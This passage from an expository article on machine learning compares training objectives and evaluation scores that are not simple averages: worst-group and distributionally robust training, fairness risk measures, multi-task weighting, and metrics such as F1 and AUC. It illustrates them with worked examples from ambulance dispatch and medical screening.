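Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, propose a method, RGD, that passes this test even though it looks non-additive. They derive it from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the largest average loss over a set of groups or data distributions. RGD multiplies each example's gradient by $e^{\gamma \min(\ell_i,\tau)}$, where $\ell_i$ is the example's loss and $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are constants. Because this factor depends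 on no other example, RGD minimises an ordinary average of a curved loss, which rises exponentially with $\ell_i$ up to $\tau$ and linearly after that.

Weights can also be negative, so the average plus twice the variance can reward a model for getting worse. For the ambulance model that is off by 20 minutes on 5 calls and by 1 minute on the other 95, each bad call has a weight of 73.2 and each of the others has a weight of −2.8, compared with 1 for every call under the plain average.

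### Whether other objectives escape the kernel machine result

The gradient identity also answers a question that Weary Travelers raised. A kernel machine stores its training examples and predicts by comparing a new input with each of them:

$$h(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,K(x,x_i).$$

The kernel $K$ measures how similar two inputs are, and the coefficients $a_i$ come from training. Pedro Domingos argued in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) that gradient descent always produces a model of roughly this kind. The blog post points out that his theorem assumes a sum of per-example losses and that one step of the proof cites additivity. The post suggests that optimising something other than such a sum might give "something more expressive than just a kernel machine".

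For smooth objectives, it would not. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, restate the proof for an average loss and infinitely small training steps, and it carries over to other objectives with one change. Let the objective be a smooth function $F$ of the model's outputs $h_1,\dots,h_n$ on the training inputs. During training the parameters move at the rate $-\nabla J$, so by the chain rule the output on any input $x$ changes at the rate

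$$\frac{dh(x)}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^n K_t(x,x_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_i}, \qquad K_t(x,x_i) = \nabla h(x)\cdot\nabla h(x_i).$$

Two inputs count as similar under this kernel if small changes to the parameters move both outputs in the same direction. After the whole run, the final output is the initial output plus one term per training example. With an average loss, $\partial F/\partial h_i$ depends only on the output for example $i$, while with a non-additive objective it depends on the other outputs as well. The formula has the same form in both cases because the chain rule is enough for the step of the proof that cites additivity.

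Avoiding the theorem would have gained little anyway, because the theorem doesn't limit what a network can compute. A conventional kernel machine has a kernel fixed before training and uses the same coefficients for every new input, whereas in Domingos's formula the kernel depends on the path that training took and the coefficients vary with the input. Guo and colleagues note that the equivalence with fixed-kernel methods holds for infinitely wide networks but fails for finite ones, which substantially outperform their fixed-kernel counterparts. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) makes Domingos's approximate result exact for classifiers of finite size, again with a kernel that training produces.

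Additivity does matter once training uses random batches. Guo and colleagues extend the formula to stochastic gradient descent and its popular variant Adam, with steps of ordinary size. Their derivation relies on the gradient from a random batch being correct on average, which is generally not the case for a non-additive objective computed batch by batch.

### Convex sets of attainable losses

Suppose training on a non-additive objective reaches a model where the gradient is zero. If we fix the weights that the objective gives to each example's loss at that model, the resulting reweighted average also has zero gradient there. Whether the model minimises that average depends on which combinations of losses the available models can achieve.

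Suppose a dispatch service cares about urban and rural callers, and let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be a model's average loss on each group. Each model is then a point $(C_1, C_2)$ in the plane. A judge who always prefers lower losses will choose a model on the Pareto front, the set of models that cannot be improved for one group without becoming worse for the other.

If the set of attainable points is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, then every model on the Pareto front minimises some weighted average of the group losses. Let $p$ be a point on the front. The points that are better than $p$ for both groups fill the quadrant below and to the left of it, and none of them is attainable. The quadrant and the attainable set are both convex and do not overlap, so a straight line through $p$ separates them. An upward-sloping line would cut through the quadrant,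 so the line has the form $\lambda_1 C_1 + \lambda_2 C_2 = \text{constant}$ with non-negative weights. No attainable point lies on its lower side, so no model has a lower weighted average than the model at $p$.

For example, suppose the models can achieve any pair of positive losses with $C_1C_2 \ge 16$. A judge who looks only at the worse-off group chooses $(4,4)$, and so does a developer who minimises the average with equal weights. A judge who prefers $(2,8)$, perhaps because urban calls are more urgent, can get it by minimising the average with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

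The two objectives still rank the other models differently. Equal weights put $(3,7)$ ahead of $(6,6)$, while the worst-group objective reverses that order. A reweighted average can also fail to single out the best model. If the front is the straight line $C_1 + C_2 = 10$, equal weights give every model on it the same score, and any other weights select one of its ends.

The argument applies to models such as linear regression with squared error, where each group's loss is a convex function of the parameters. Averaging the parameters of two such models gives a model whose loss in each group is no higher than the average of the two original losses. The attainable set may not be convex, but adding every point that is worse than an attainable one makes it convex without changing the front.

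### When no weights select the preferred model

This guarantee does not extend to neural networks. Suppose only three models are available, with group losses of $(0,10)$, $(10,0)$ and $(6,6)$. All three are on the Pareto front, and the worst-group judge chooses $(6,6)$. With weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, their average losses are $10(1-\lambda)$, $10\lambda$ and 6. One of the first two is always 5 or less, so no choice of weights selects $(6,6)$.

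Squaring each group's loss before adding them solves this. The sum is then 100 for each lopsided model and 72 for the balanced one. If the balanced model had losses of $(8,8)$ instead, its sum would be 128, and the developer would need a higher power, as with the dispatcher's ranking.

But a sum of squared group losses is additive only across groups. Each group's loss is an average over examples, and squaring it produces products of losses on different examples. Squaring each example's loss before averaging gives a different objective, which depends on how the errors are spread within each group. The three pairs of numbers do not show that spread.

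Another way to fill the gap is to choose at random between two models each time an input arrives, as Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) propose in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*. Choosing between the first two models with equal probability gives each group an expected loss of 5, which is better than 6 for both. If all such lotteries are allowed, the attainable set is convex, so every point on its front minimises some weighted average. But the weights still don't determine the lottery, because under equal weights the first two models and every lottery between them score 5.

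A judge might refuse the coin because it equalises only expected losses. If the service tosses it once and keeps the result, one group is certain to end up with a loss of 10. Each group's expected loss is 5, but the expected value of the larger loss is 10, and a worst-group judge may care about the second figure. Tossing the coin for every call brings both groups' average losses close to 5 in the long run, but callers with identical emergencies then get different treatment, and whether a lottery makes that fair is a separate question.

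### Worst-group training and data curation

Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, ask how much of the convex argument survives for neural networks. They have a practical dispute in mind. When a system works badly for a minority, some researchers blame the training data and others the algorithm. Adjusting the share of each group in the data amounts to reweighting the average, while worst-group training changes the objective to

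$$\min_w \max_k C_k(w),$$

where $C_k(w)$ is the average loss on group $k$.

Słowik and Bottou illustrate the problem with a linear classifier and two groups whose correct dividing lines differ. When trained to minimise the average loss, the classifier was right for 97 per cent of the majority but only 58 per cent of the minority. With worst-group training, it was right for 83 and 82 per cent. They report that average accuracy rose from 77.5 to 82.5 per cent, but this average counts the two groups equally. The share of people classified correctly would fall if the majority made up more than about 63 per cent of the population. With a 90 per cent majority, it would fall from 93.1 to 82.9 per cent.

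Their first theorem concerns a local minimum $w^*$ of the worst-group objective, a model that no small change to the parameters improves. If the group losses are differentiable there, some non-negative weights that add up to 1 satisfy

$$\sum_k \lambda_k \nabla C_k(w^*) = 0.$$

The proof is by contradiction. If no such weights existed, there would be a direction in which all the group losses fall. A small step in that direction would lower the largest loss, so $w^*$ would not be a local minimum.

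A converse, their third theorem, requires calibration constants, which adjust the standard for each group. The calibrated objective is

$$\min_w \max_k \bigl(C_k(w) - r_k\bigr).$$

If $w^*$ is a local minimum of some reweighted average, it is also a local minimum of this objective with $r_k = C_k(w^*)$. With these constants, every adjusted loss is 0 at $w^*$. A nearby model could do better only by lowering all the group losses, which would lower the reweighted average too.

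Constants of this kind describe what the developer is willing to accept. Suppose the second group's recordings come from faulty microphones, so no model can get its loss below 8, while a model could reach 1 on the first group. Plain worst-group training prefers $(8,8)$ to $(2,9)$, which makes the service much worse for the first group because of the second group's poor data. If each constant is the best loss attainable for that group alone, here 1 and 8, subtracting the constants gives adjusted losses of $(7,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so training prefers $(2,9)$.

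Słowik and Bottou recommend this choice of constants because it also provides a check. No single model can do better on a group than the best model for that group alone. The developer should therefore train a model for each group separately first, and look for better data or a better type of model if any result is unacceptable. The developer can then train one system for everyone, release it on a trial basis and look through its worst cases for a group that nobody had thought of.

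The two theorems do not quite match. The converse starts from a minimum of the reweighted average, but the first theorem guarantees only a zero gradient, which could also be a maximum. Słowik and Bottou give an example with one parameter and two groups:

$$C_1(w) = \tanh(1+w) + \epsilon w^2, \qquad C_2(w) = \tanh(1-w) + \epsilon w^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The larger of the two losses is lowest at $w=0$, where both are about 0.76. Only equal weights make the gradient zero there. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, however, the equally weighted average falls from 0.76 at $w=0$ to 0.49 at $w=1$ or $w=-1$. The worst-group judge's best model is a local maximum of the only reweighted average that could have selected it.

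A program can still reach this model by changing the weights at every step. If it always puts all the weight on the group with the larger loss, it lowers $C_1$ when $w$ is positive and $C_2$ when $w$ is negative. Both moves bring $w$ back towards 0, and with shrinking steps $w$ converges to 0. Each group gets about half the weight over the run, but a program that kept the weights equal throughout would move away from 0.

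The algorithms that developers commonly use for deep networks change the group weights more slowly. In the version Słowik and Bottou describe, the program repeatedly trains on a weighted mixture of the groups, measures each group's loss and shifts some weight towards the groups with the highest adjusted losses. The weights are running averages, so they change less and less. Such an algorithm misses a worst-group minimum that is not also a minimum of the mixture. Słowik and Bottou conclude that, for practical purposes, running it is not substantially different from minimising a well-chosen reweighted average.

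They suspect that large networks rarely have the problem in the tanh example, because measurements during training show that most directions on the loss surface are flat, a few curve strongly upwards, and any downward curvature is very weak. They call this a safe bet, but it remains a conjecture.

Their second theorem extends the first to infinitely many distributions, as in training against adversarial examples. These are images altered so slightly that people see no difference, but the classifier's output changes. Under some technical conditions, there is again a single distribution of images for which the robust model has zero gradient. That distribution depends on which alterations the developer counts as invisible, so the developer would have to decide this before finding the right training images.

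### Fairness risk measures

Fairness risk measures fall between judging a model only by its worst group's loss and judging it by the average, which ignores how unequal the groups are. They summarise the group losses with measures that financial analysts use for uncertain losses, such as CVaR.

In *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, Dentcheva and Tian (2026) use coherent risk measures, meaning measures that satisfy four conditions. The measure never falls when a group's loss rises. Adding the same amount to every group's loss adds that amount to the measure. Multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the measure by that number. The measure is also convex, so its value for a weighted average of two lists of losses is never higher than the same weighted average of its values for the two lists. Dentcheva and Tian cite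 Robert Williamson and Aditya Menon's 2019 proof that every fairness risk measure satisfying certain natural axioms is coherent.

Apart from a technical continuity condition, coherence implies that the measure is a worst-case reweighted average:

$$\rho(C_1,\dots,C_K) = \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \sum_k \lambda_k C_k.$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the set of allowed group weightings. If it contains only one weighting, the measure is a fixed average, and if it contains every weighting, the measure is the largest group loss. A judge who accepts the axioms is therefore committed to some form of DRO over the groups, and only has to choose how far the weights may vary.

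One of the measures that Dentcheva and Tian use is the average loss plus $\kappa$ times the expected excess above that average, where $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1. For two equally large groups with losses of $(0,10)$, the average is 5 and the expected excess is 2.5, so the measure is $5 + 2.5\kappa$. For losses of $(6,6)$ it is 6, which is lower when $\kappa$ is above 0.4. At $\kappa = 1$, the measure for $(0,10)$ is 7.5, the same as a weighted average with a quarter of the weight on the first group and three quarters on the second.

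The sum of squared group losses is not coherent. It ranks $(6,6)$ as better than $(0,10)$, but if every loss rises by 10, the totals become 512 for $(16,16)$ and 500 for $(10,20)$, and the ranking reverses. This can't happen with a coherent measure, which must add the same amount to both scores when every loss rises by the same amount. A judge who cares less about a gap of 10 when everyone is badly served would reject that requirement.

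All of this assumes a list of groups. Dentcheva and Tian warn that a model can be fair with respect to each attribute separately, such as sex or ethnicity, and still be very unfair to people with a particular combination of them.

### How often fixed weights fail

Hu, Xian and colleagues studied a case simple enough to show exactly when weighted sums miss part of the Pareto front. A single network performs $k$ prediction tasks on the same inputs. It compresses each input linearly into $q$ numbers shared by all the tasks, and uses a separate linear combination of those numbers to make the prediction for each task. Each task's loss is the squared error.

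If $q$ is at least $k$, the network can represent the best linear predictor for every task at once. The Pareto front is then a single point, and minimizing the weighted average loss reaches it for any positive weights. Hu, Xian and colleagues expect the same of any network that is wide enough. With a large model, the choice of weights may therefore not matter on the training data, although the model's errors on new data can still differ between groups.

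If $q$ is smaller than $k$, the tasks compete for the model's limited capacity. For $q=1$ and for $q=k-1$, the attainable losses form $2^{k-1}$ curved surfaces, which meet along creases. A point on a crease can be on the Pareto front but lie in a dent, where minimising a weighted sum cannot select it, as with $(6,6)$.

For $q=1$, weighted sums reach the whole front if one can reverse the signs of some tasks' best predictions so that no two are negatively correlated. Reversing a sign doesn't change the achievable losses, because the task can multiply the shared number by −1. The condition is also necessary under mild assumptions about the shape of the front.

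With three tasks whose correlations are all non-zero, one can check the condition by counting the negative correlations. Reversing a task changes the sign of two of the three correlations, so it never changes whether the number of negative ones is odd or even. If two are negative, reversing the task they share makes all three positive. If one or three are negative, at least one stays negative whichever tasks are reversed, and weighted sums miss part of the front. For tasks drawn at random from a symmetric distribution, the probability that the condition holds shrinks exponentially with the square of the number of tasks.

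Hu, Xian and colleagues tested this on SARCOS, a dataset for predicting the torques in a robot arm, with three tasks that violate the condition and $q=1$. They trained 100,000 models, each with fixed weights drawn at random. The models clustered at the corners and along parts of the edges of the front, where one or two tasks do well at the expense of the rest. A large region in the middle was empty. Two versions of the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) reached that region.

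MGDA also adds up weighted gradients. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (Lin, Zhen and colleagues, 2019) shows that MGDA recomputes the weights at every step to make the combined gradient as short as possible. It stops when this gradient is zero, meaning no small change improves all the tasks at once. That can happen anywhere on the front, so the model MGDA finds is not necessarily the one the judge prefers. Lin and colleagues' own method divides the possible combinations of losses into sectors and searches for a model in the sector the developer chooses, again with weights that change during training.

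Lin and colleagues demonstrated the difference on an artificial problem with two losses. The extreme solutions have losses of about $(0, 0.98)$ and $(0.98, 0)$, and the balanced one has $(0.63, 0.63)$. In 100 runs with different fixed weights, every run ended at an extreme. Ten runs of their own method produced solutions spread along the whole Pareto front.

In a more realistic test, a network estimated the position and orientation of a car's camera from its images. With equal fixed weights, the errors were 7.84 metres and 2.31 degrees, compared with 7.72 metres and 2.16 degrees for the middle setting of the new method. Each of the three fixed weightings tested was worse on both errors than some setting of the new method, but a developer who tried more weightings might have found one that matched it.

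Better tuning has changed the outcome of such comparisons before. Hu, Xian and colleagues cite two 2022 studies, by Kurin and colleagues and by Xin and colleagues, in which carefully tuned fixed weights matched or beat the specialised methods on neural networks. They don't dispute these results and call for a theory to explain why fixed weights work so well there. Their own theorems cover only linear networks with the two extreme widths.

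Kumar and colleagues compared RGD to equal weighting and to an established method for the tilted loss on image classification. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly. In the imbalanced datasets, the largest class has 100 times as many training images as the smallest.

| Dataset | Equal weights | Tilted loss | RGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.44 | 78.03 | 79.11 |
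| CIFAR-10, imbalanced | 71.75 | 72.20 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-100, imbalanced | 38.35 | 39.75 | 41.47 |
| CIFAR-10, 40 per cent wrong labels | 70.77 | 73.17 | 88.90 |

RGD's gains are modest except where many labels are wrong. In that case, the tilted loss had a standard deviation of 31.59 points, compared with 0.15 for RGD, which suggests that some runs with the tilted loss failed almost completely. RGD caps the weight that any example can receive, so a wrong label can't dominate training.

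Both objectives rank models as a sum of per-example losses does, so these comparisons are evidence about curved losses, not about non-additive objectives. A curved loss was sometimes enough to improve the worst cases as well as the average. When a model had to learn many small character-recognition tasks from one example per character, RGD raised accuracy on the worst tenth of tasks from 84.33 to 86.61 per cent, and overall accuracy from 91.28 to 93.01 per cent.

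### Weights that nobody knows beforehand

When the right weights exist, they depend on the attainable losses as well as the judge's preference. Suppose the developer in the convex example switches to a different type of model, for which the attainable losses satisfy $C_1C_2^2 \ge 64$, while the worst-group judge's preference stays the same. The best choice is still $(4,4)$, but the weights that select it are now one third and two thirds. With the old equal weights, training would end at about $(2.5, 5.0)$, and the worse-off group's loss would be about 5 instead of 4.

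The same can happen whenever the data change. Słowik and Bottou conclude that no training set is robust for every purpose, since the right mixture depends on the losses, the groups and the calibration constants. The error weights equivalent to the F-measure, a score for classifiers, are unknown beforehand for the same reason. The developer can set the calibration constants and let training find the mixture weights. The constants are easier to set because they are in units of loss, and the developer can compare them with the loss each group could reach on its own.

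Finding them requires good estimates of the losses, but the estimates can be poor for small groups. In 2020 Shiori Sagawa and colleagues applied worst-group training to neural networks, using known groups. They added a penalty to each group's loss that is larger when the group has fewer training examples. Słowik and Bottou explain that the penalty is there because a model may do worse on new members of a small group than the group's training loss suggests.

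Small batches make the estimates worse. A batch of 32 contains an average of 0.32 examples from the worst 1 per cent of the dataset, and 72 per cent of such batches contain none. Suppose a model is off by 20 minutes on 1 per cent of calls and by 1 minute on the rest, so that its CVaR at 1 per cent is 20 minutes. If the program computes CVaR in each batch, it gets 20 when the batch contains a bad call and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of about 6.2. Most batches contain no bad calls, so in most steps all the weight goes to calls the model already handles well.

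Averaging over more batches doesn't remove this error, because the average settles at 6.2. For other objectives, the error goes in the opposite direction. Suppose half of a group's losses are 0 and half are 12, so the group's average loss is 6 and its square is $6^2 = 36$. If each batch contains four independently drawn members of the group, the expected square of the batch average is 45, because squaring adds the batch average's variance of 9. Multiplying the averages of two independent batches gives 36 in expectation, but takes twice as many examples.

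Kumar and colleagues list similar drawbacks in earlier methods for DRO. Some keep a weight for every example in the dataset, which is impractical for the largest datasets. Others need two gradient computations per step, or a running average of the weights with an extra setting to tune. RGD avoids these drawbacks because it computes each example's weight from that example's loss alone. For the same reason, it cannot make the weight on one example depend on the errors in the rest of the dataset.

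## Scores computed from the whole set of predictions

For some common classifier scores, how much one error changes the score depends on the other errors. Suppose a hospital tests two classifiers on 1,000 scans, of which 10 show a tumour. Classifier A always answers "no tumour" and is right on 99 per cent of the scans. The hospital would still rather use classifier B, which finds 8 of the tumours but raises 12 false alarms, so it is right on only 98.6 per cent.

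### Precision, recall and the F-measure

Precision is the share of flagged scans that really show a tumour, and recall is the share of tumours that the classifier flags. B has a precision of 8/20 = 0.4 and a recall of 8/10 = 0.8. The F1 score, the most widely used version of the F-measure, is the harmonic mean of the two. With $P$ positives (here, scans with a tumour), $m$ misses and $a$ false alarms, it is

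$$F_1 = \frac{2}{1/\text{precision} + 1/\text{recall}} = \frac{2(P-m)}{2P-m+a}.$$

B scores 16/30, or about 0.53, and A scores 0. The harmonic mean is low whenever precision or recall is low. A classifier that flags every scan has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01. The ordinary average of the two is about 0.5, but F1 is 0.02.

The F1 formula leaves out correct rejections, so if the hospital added a million healthy scans that both classifiers correctly rejected, their scores would stay the same. This suits tasks that aim to find members of a rare class, such as document search. The omission also makes the choice of positive class a value judgement. Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015), in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, note that F1 changes if the labels are swapped. With healthy scans as the positive class, A would score 0.995 and B 0.993, so the useless classifier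 would rank first.

A parameter $\beta$ adjusts the balance between precision and recall:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)(P-m)}{(1+\beta^2)P-m+a}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ this is precision, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches recall.

### Why fixed costs cannot reproduce the ranking

A penalty for each miss and a penalty for each false alarm cannot replace F1. To see why, suppose two classifiers differ on only three scans. The first finds a tumour and raises two false alarms, while the second misses that tumour and raises none. They agree on the other nine tumours, and neither raises any other false alarms.

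| Other nine tumours | F1 with the tumour found and two false alarms | F1 with the tumour missed and no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All found | 20/22 = 0.91 | 18/19 = 0.95 |
| Seven missed | 6/15 = 0.40 | 4/12 = 0.33 |

The preference reverses even though the classifiers behave identically on the scans that changed. F1 therefore violates separability, and no sum of per-example losses can rank classifiers the way F1 does, even if the loss differs from scan to scan. The first miss lowers F1 as much as about 1.1 false alarms would, and the eighth lowers it as much as 5 would.

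A patient whose tumour goes unnoticed is no worse off if the classifier has also missed seven others, which counts against defending this on the grounds that each find matters more when the classifier makes few of them. Precision alone has the same structure, since it divides by the number of scans flagged. *Binary Classification with Karmic, Threshold-Quasi-Concave Metrics* (Yan, Koyejo and colleagues, 2018) gives precision as a simple example of a measure that is not a sum of losses on individual samples.

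### A weighted average with the same best classifier

F1 can still share its best classifier with a weighted average. Puthiya Parambath and colleagues prove this for any score whose contours, the sets of error counts with equal scores, are flat. For F1, the steps are short. The denominator $2P-m+a$ is always positive, so F1 is at least $t$ exactly when

$$2(P-m) \ge t(2P-m+a).$$

Collecting the misses and false alarms on one side gives

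$$(2-t)\,m + t\,a \le 2P(1-t).$$

For a given $t$, this is a limit on a weighted sum of errors, where each miss has weight $2-t$ and each false alarm has weight $t$. A miss therefore counts as much as $(2-t)/t$ false alarms, which is about 1.1 when $t = 18/19$ and 5 when $t = 1/3$, as in the example.

Let $t^*$ be the highest F1 that any available classifier achieves. The weighted sum with $t = t^*$ is then never below $2P(1-t^*)$, and it equals that value only for classifiers that achieve $t^*$. The best classifier by F1 is therefore also the best by a weighted average whose weights depend on $t^*$.

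This argument works for any set of classifiers, without the convexity that other judgements may require, because the contours of F1 are straight lines. But F1 and the weighted average still rank the remaining classifiers differently. If the best classifier has one miss and no false alarms, then $t^* = 18/19$, and the weighted average ranks a classifier with eight misses above one with seven misses and two false alarms. F1 ranks them the other way round. As with the threshold in CVaR, the developer needs to know how good the best model is to write down the right average.

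### Half of the best attainable F1

The same costs give a rule for single inputs. If an input is positive with probability $p$, predicting negative has an expected cost of $(2-t^*)p$ and predicting positive has an expected cost of $t^*(1-p)$. Predicting positive is cheaper when

$$(2-t^*)\,p > t^*(1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{t^*}{2}.$$

A classifier that is given each input's true probability of being positive, and can label each input separately, maximizes F1 by predicting positive whenever that probability exceeds half the best attainable F1.

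In an example from Puthiya Parambath and colleagues, three types of input make up 65, 30 and 5 per cent of the population and are positive with probabilities of 0.70, 0.40 and 0.15. Flagging only the first type gives an F1 of 0.738, flagging the first two gives 0.750, and flagging all three gives 0.736. The rule sets the threshold at 0.375, half of the highest F1, so it correctly flags the first two types. A developer who wanted the fewest errors would use a threshold of 0.5 and flag only the first.

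The threshold never exceeds one half, and it falls as the problem gets harder. Suppose the best attainable F1 is 0.8 at one hospital and 0.5 at another, which has older scanners. A patient with a 30 per cent chance of a tumour would be recalled at the second hospital, where the threshold is 0.25, but not at the first, where it is 0.4. If a scanner gave no information, every patient's chance of a tumour would be the base rate of 1 per cent. The best F1 would then be 0.0198 and the threshold 0.0099, so a hospital maximising F1 would recall every patient. If the hospital can say how many false alarms are as bad as one missed tumour, that ratio is a better guide to treating patients than F1.

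### Searching for the costs

Since $t^*$ is unknown before training, Puthiya Parambath and colleagues train classifiers with a range of error weights and keep the one with the highest F1 on held-out data. The weights don't have to be exact. If a classifier's weighted sum of errors exceeds the minimum by $\delta$, its F1 falls short of $t^*$ by $\delta/(2P-m+a)$, which is at most $\delta/P$. An excess of 1 therefore lowers F1 by at most 0.1 with 10 positives and by at most 0.001 with 1,000. So for a dataset of a given size, the weights tried have to be closer together when positives are rare.

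The usual shortcut is to train once without special costs and then move the threshold. Puthiya Parambath and colleagues compared the two methods, using 19 cost ratios, on datasets where each example can have several labels. The table gives the F1 score, averaged over the labels and in per cent, for support vector machines, which separate classes with a wide margin. Each score is an average over five random splits of the data, reported without a standard deviation.

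| Dataset and type of boundary | Plain training | Threshold only | Costs only | Costs and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCV1, linear | 46.6 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 54.5 |
| Scene, linear | 66.2 | 69.6 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| Siam, linear | 48.1 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 53.4 |
| Yeast, linear | 39.1 | 46.2 | 47.2 | 46.3 |
| Scene, curved | 68.9 | 68.3 | 70.5 | 70.9 |
| Yeast, curved | 48.6 | 48.5 | 48.8 | 47.9 |

With linear boundaries, moving the threshold gave most of the improvement, and on RCV1 it did better than changing the costs alone. With curved boundaries on Scene, moving only the threshold gave a score 2.6 points lower than changing both, and slightly lower than plain training.

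With the right costs, the classifier that minimises the weighted average of errors also maximises F1, so in theory no separate threshold should be needed. In practice, training can miss that classifier because it minimises a smooth substitute for the error counts used in the theory. On an artificial dataset with a best possible F1 of 67.5 per cent, a support vector machine with adjusted costs reached only 58.0 per cent. It reached the optimum once the researchers also tuned its threshold.

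With several labels, the developer also has to choose how to combine the results across labels. Macro-F1 computes F1 for each label and averages the results, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Micro-F1 pools the misses and false alarms of all labels, then computes a single F1. On RCV1, with costs and thresholds both tuned, the linear machine reached a micro-F1 of 50.2 per cent when the researchers selected it for that score and 44.2 per cent when they selected it for macro-F1.

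### The area under the ROC curve

Many classifiers give each input a number, and the user chooses the threshold later. The ROC curve plots recall against the share of negatives flagged as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under this curve (AUC) is the share of all pairs of one positive and one negative in which the positive has the higher number, with ties counting as half. If there are $P$ positives with numbers $s_i$, $Q$ negatives with numbers $r_j$ and no ties, then

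$$1 - \text{AUC} = \frac{1}{PQ}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{j=1}^{Q} \mathbf{1}[s_i < r_j].$$

This is an average loss whose examples are pairs. A developer can train on it by drawing a random positive and a random negative and penalising a smooth function of the difference between the numbers the model gives them. On average, the gradient from these draws equals the gradient of the smooth objective.

AUC, however, is not an average over single inputs. Suppose model A scores two positives 0.9 and 0.3, and model B scores both 0.6. If both models score the only negative 0.5, B orders both pairs correctly and A only one. If they both score it 0.7, A gets one pair right and B gets none. Which model has the higher AUC therefore depends on the negative's score, even though that score is the same for both models. This can't happen with a sum over inputs, because the negative would add the same amount to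 each model's total.

Easy negatives raise AUC but not F1. Suppose a model ranks 20 healthy scans first, then the 10 tumours, then the remaining 970 healthy scans. Its AUC is $1 - 20/990$, or about 0.98. But to find any tumours, the hospital must accept at least 20 false alarms, so the best F1 at any threshold is 0.5. Adding 9,000 healthy scans at the bottom of the list would raise AUC to about 0.998 and leave that F1 unchanged.

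### Which other scores reduce to a weighted average

Ramaswamy, Narasimhan and Agarwal (2015), in *Consistent Classification Algorithms for Multi-class Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics*, classify scores by the shape of the formula that computes them from error counts. Accuracy is linear, and so is the mean of the recalls for each class, which is an average over examples weighted in inverse proportion to class size. The developer knows these weights before training, and the weighted average ranks models in the same order as the score.

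F1 belongs to a family of ratios whose numerator and denominator are both linear in the counts. Each of these ratios has the same best classifier as some weighted average loss, with weights that depend on the ratio's best attainable value. The family includes the Jaccard index, $(P-m)/(P+a)$, which equals $F_1/(2-F_1)$ and so gives the same ranking of classifiers as F1 when there is a single positive class.

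The geometric and harmonic means of the recalls for each class have curved contours, so the argument for F1 doesn't apply to them. Yan and colleagues discuss a counterexample that Harikrishna Narasimhan and colleagues published in 2014. Three types of input make up 25, 50 and 25 per cent of the population, and their probabilities of being positive are 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Flagging only the middle type gives a recall of 0.5 for both classes, so the harmonic mean is 0.5. Flagging only the third type, or the second and third, gives 0.38. Yet no weighting of misses and false alarms makes it best to flag only the middle type, because if flagging an input with a probability of 0.50 is worthwhile, flagging one with a probability of 0.51 is even more so.

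A classifier that randomizes does better than any of these. If it always flags the third type and flags the middle type half the time, both recalls are 0.505. Equal costs allow this solution but don't single it out, because flagging and not flagging the middle type then have the same expected cost. This problem arises because half the population has exactly the same probability. Yan and colleagues prove that if probabilities vary continuously across the population, a threshold is optimal for a broad class of scores. The main condition is that the score improves at some minimum rate as errors turn into correct predictions.

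With many classes, searching for weights becomes impractical, because ten classes allow 90 kinds of confusion, each with its own weight. Ramaswamy and colleagues instead solve a sequence of weighted problems. In each round, their program computes how fast the score changes with each kind of error and uses those rates as weights. It then finds a classifier for those weights and mixes it with the earlier ones. They prove that the mixture's score approaches the best possible as the data grow, if the score is a concave function of the counts. The proof covers the geometric and harmonic means, but not macro-F1.

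All these results apply the formula to expected counts, as if there were one infinitely large test set. A developer may instead care about the expected score on test sets of a fixed size, which can differ. Suppose a classifier flags a single patient whose probability of a tumour is 0.5. The F1 on that patient alone is 1 or 0, so its expected value is 0.5, but the F1 of the expected counts is 2/3. Natarajan, Koyejo and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Decision-Theoretic Classification Using Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics*, show which inputs it is best to flag in a fixed test set. They assume that the score rises with the number of positives found when the numbers of flagged and positive inputs stay the same. It is then best to flag the inputs with the highest probabilities, down to a cut-off that may depend on the test set. For 20 patients, this leaves 21 sets of patients to compare instead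 of more than a million.

### Guarantees for restricted models and finite data

Much of this theory, including results that Oluwasanmi Koyejo and colleagues published in 2014, assumes unlimited data and a classifier that can be any function. Developers have limited data and a particular type of model. The two cases can differ greatly, because moving the threshold of a linear classifier shifts its boundary without changing its direction. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) gives a simulated example in which the best line for an F-measure also points in a different direction from the line that ordinary training finds.

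Their method can find $t^*$ by repeated halving. For each guess $t$, the developer looks for the classifier with the lowest weighted sum of errors. If that sum is at most $2P(1-t)$, an F1 of $t$ is attainable and the next guess is higher. Otherwise, the next guess is lower. Ten halvings narrow the range from a width of 1 to about 0.001. In practice the developer can only estimate the lowest sum, so Mao and colleagues prove a version that allows for the error. With high probability, the final F1 is within $4\epsilon/\pi$ of the best that the chosen type of model can achieve, where $\pi$ is the share of positives and $\epsilon$ bounds the error in the weighted loss per example.

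This guarantee is weakest when positive examples are rare, which is also when F1 is most useful. If 1 per cent of examples are positive, the factor $4/\pi$ is 400. The error $\epsilon$ also includes a term for the model's inability to choose the best output for each input separately, and more data don't shrink that term. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that $\epsilon$ may be large for very large networks too.

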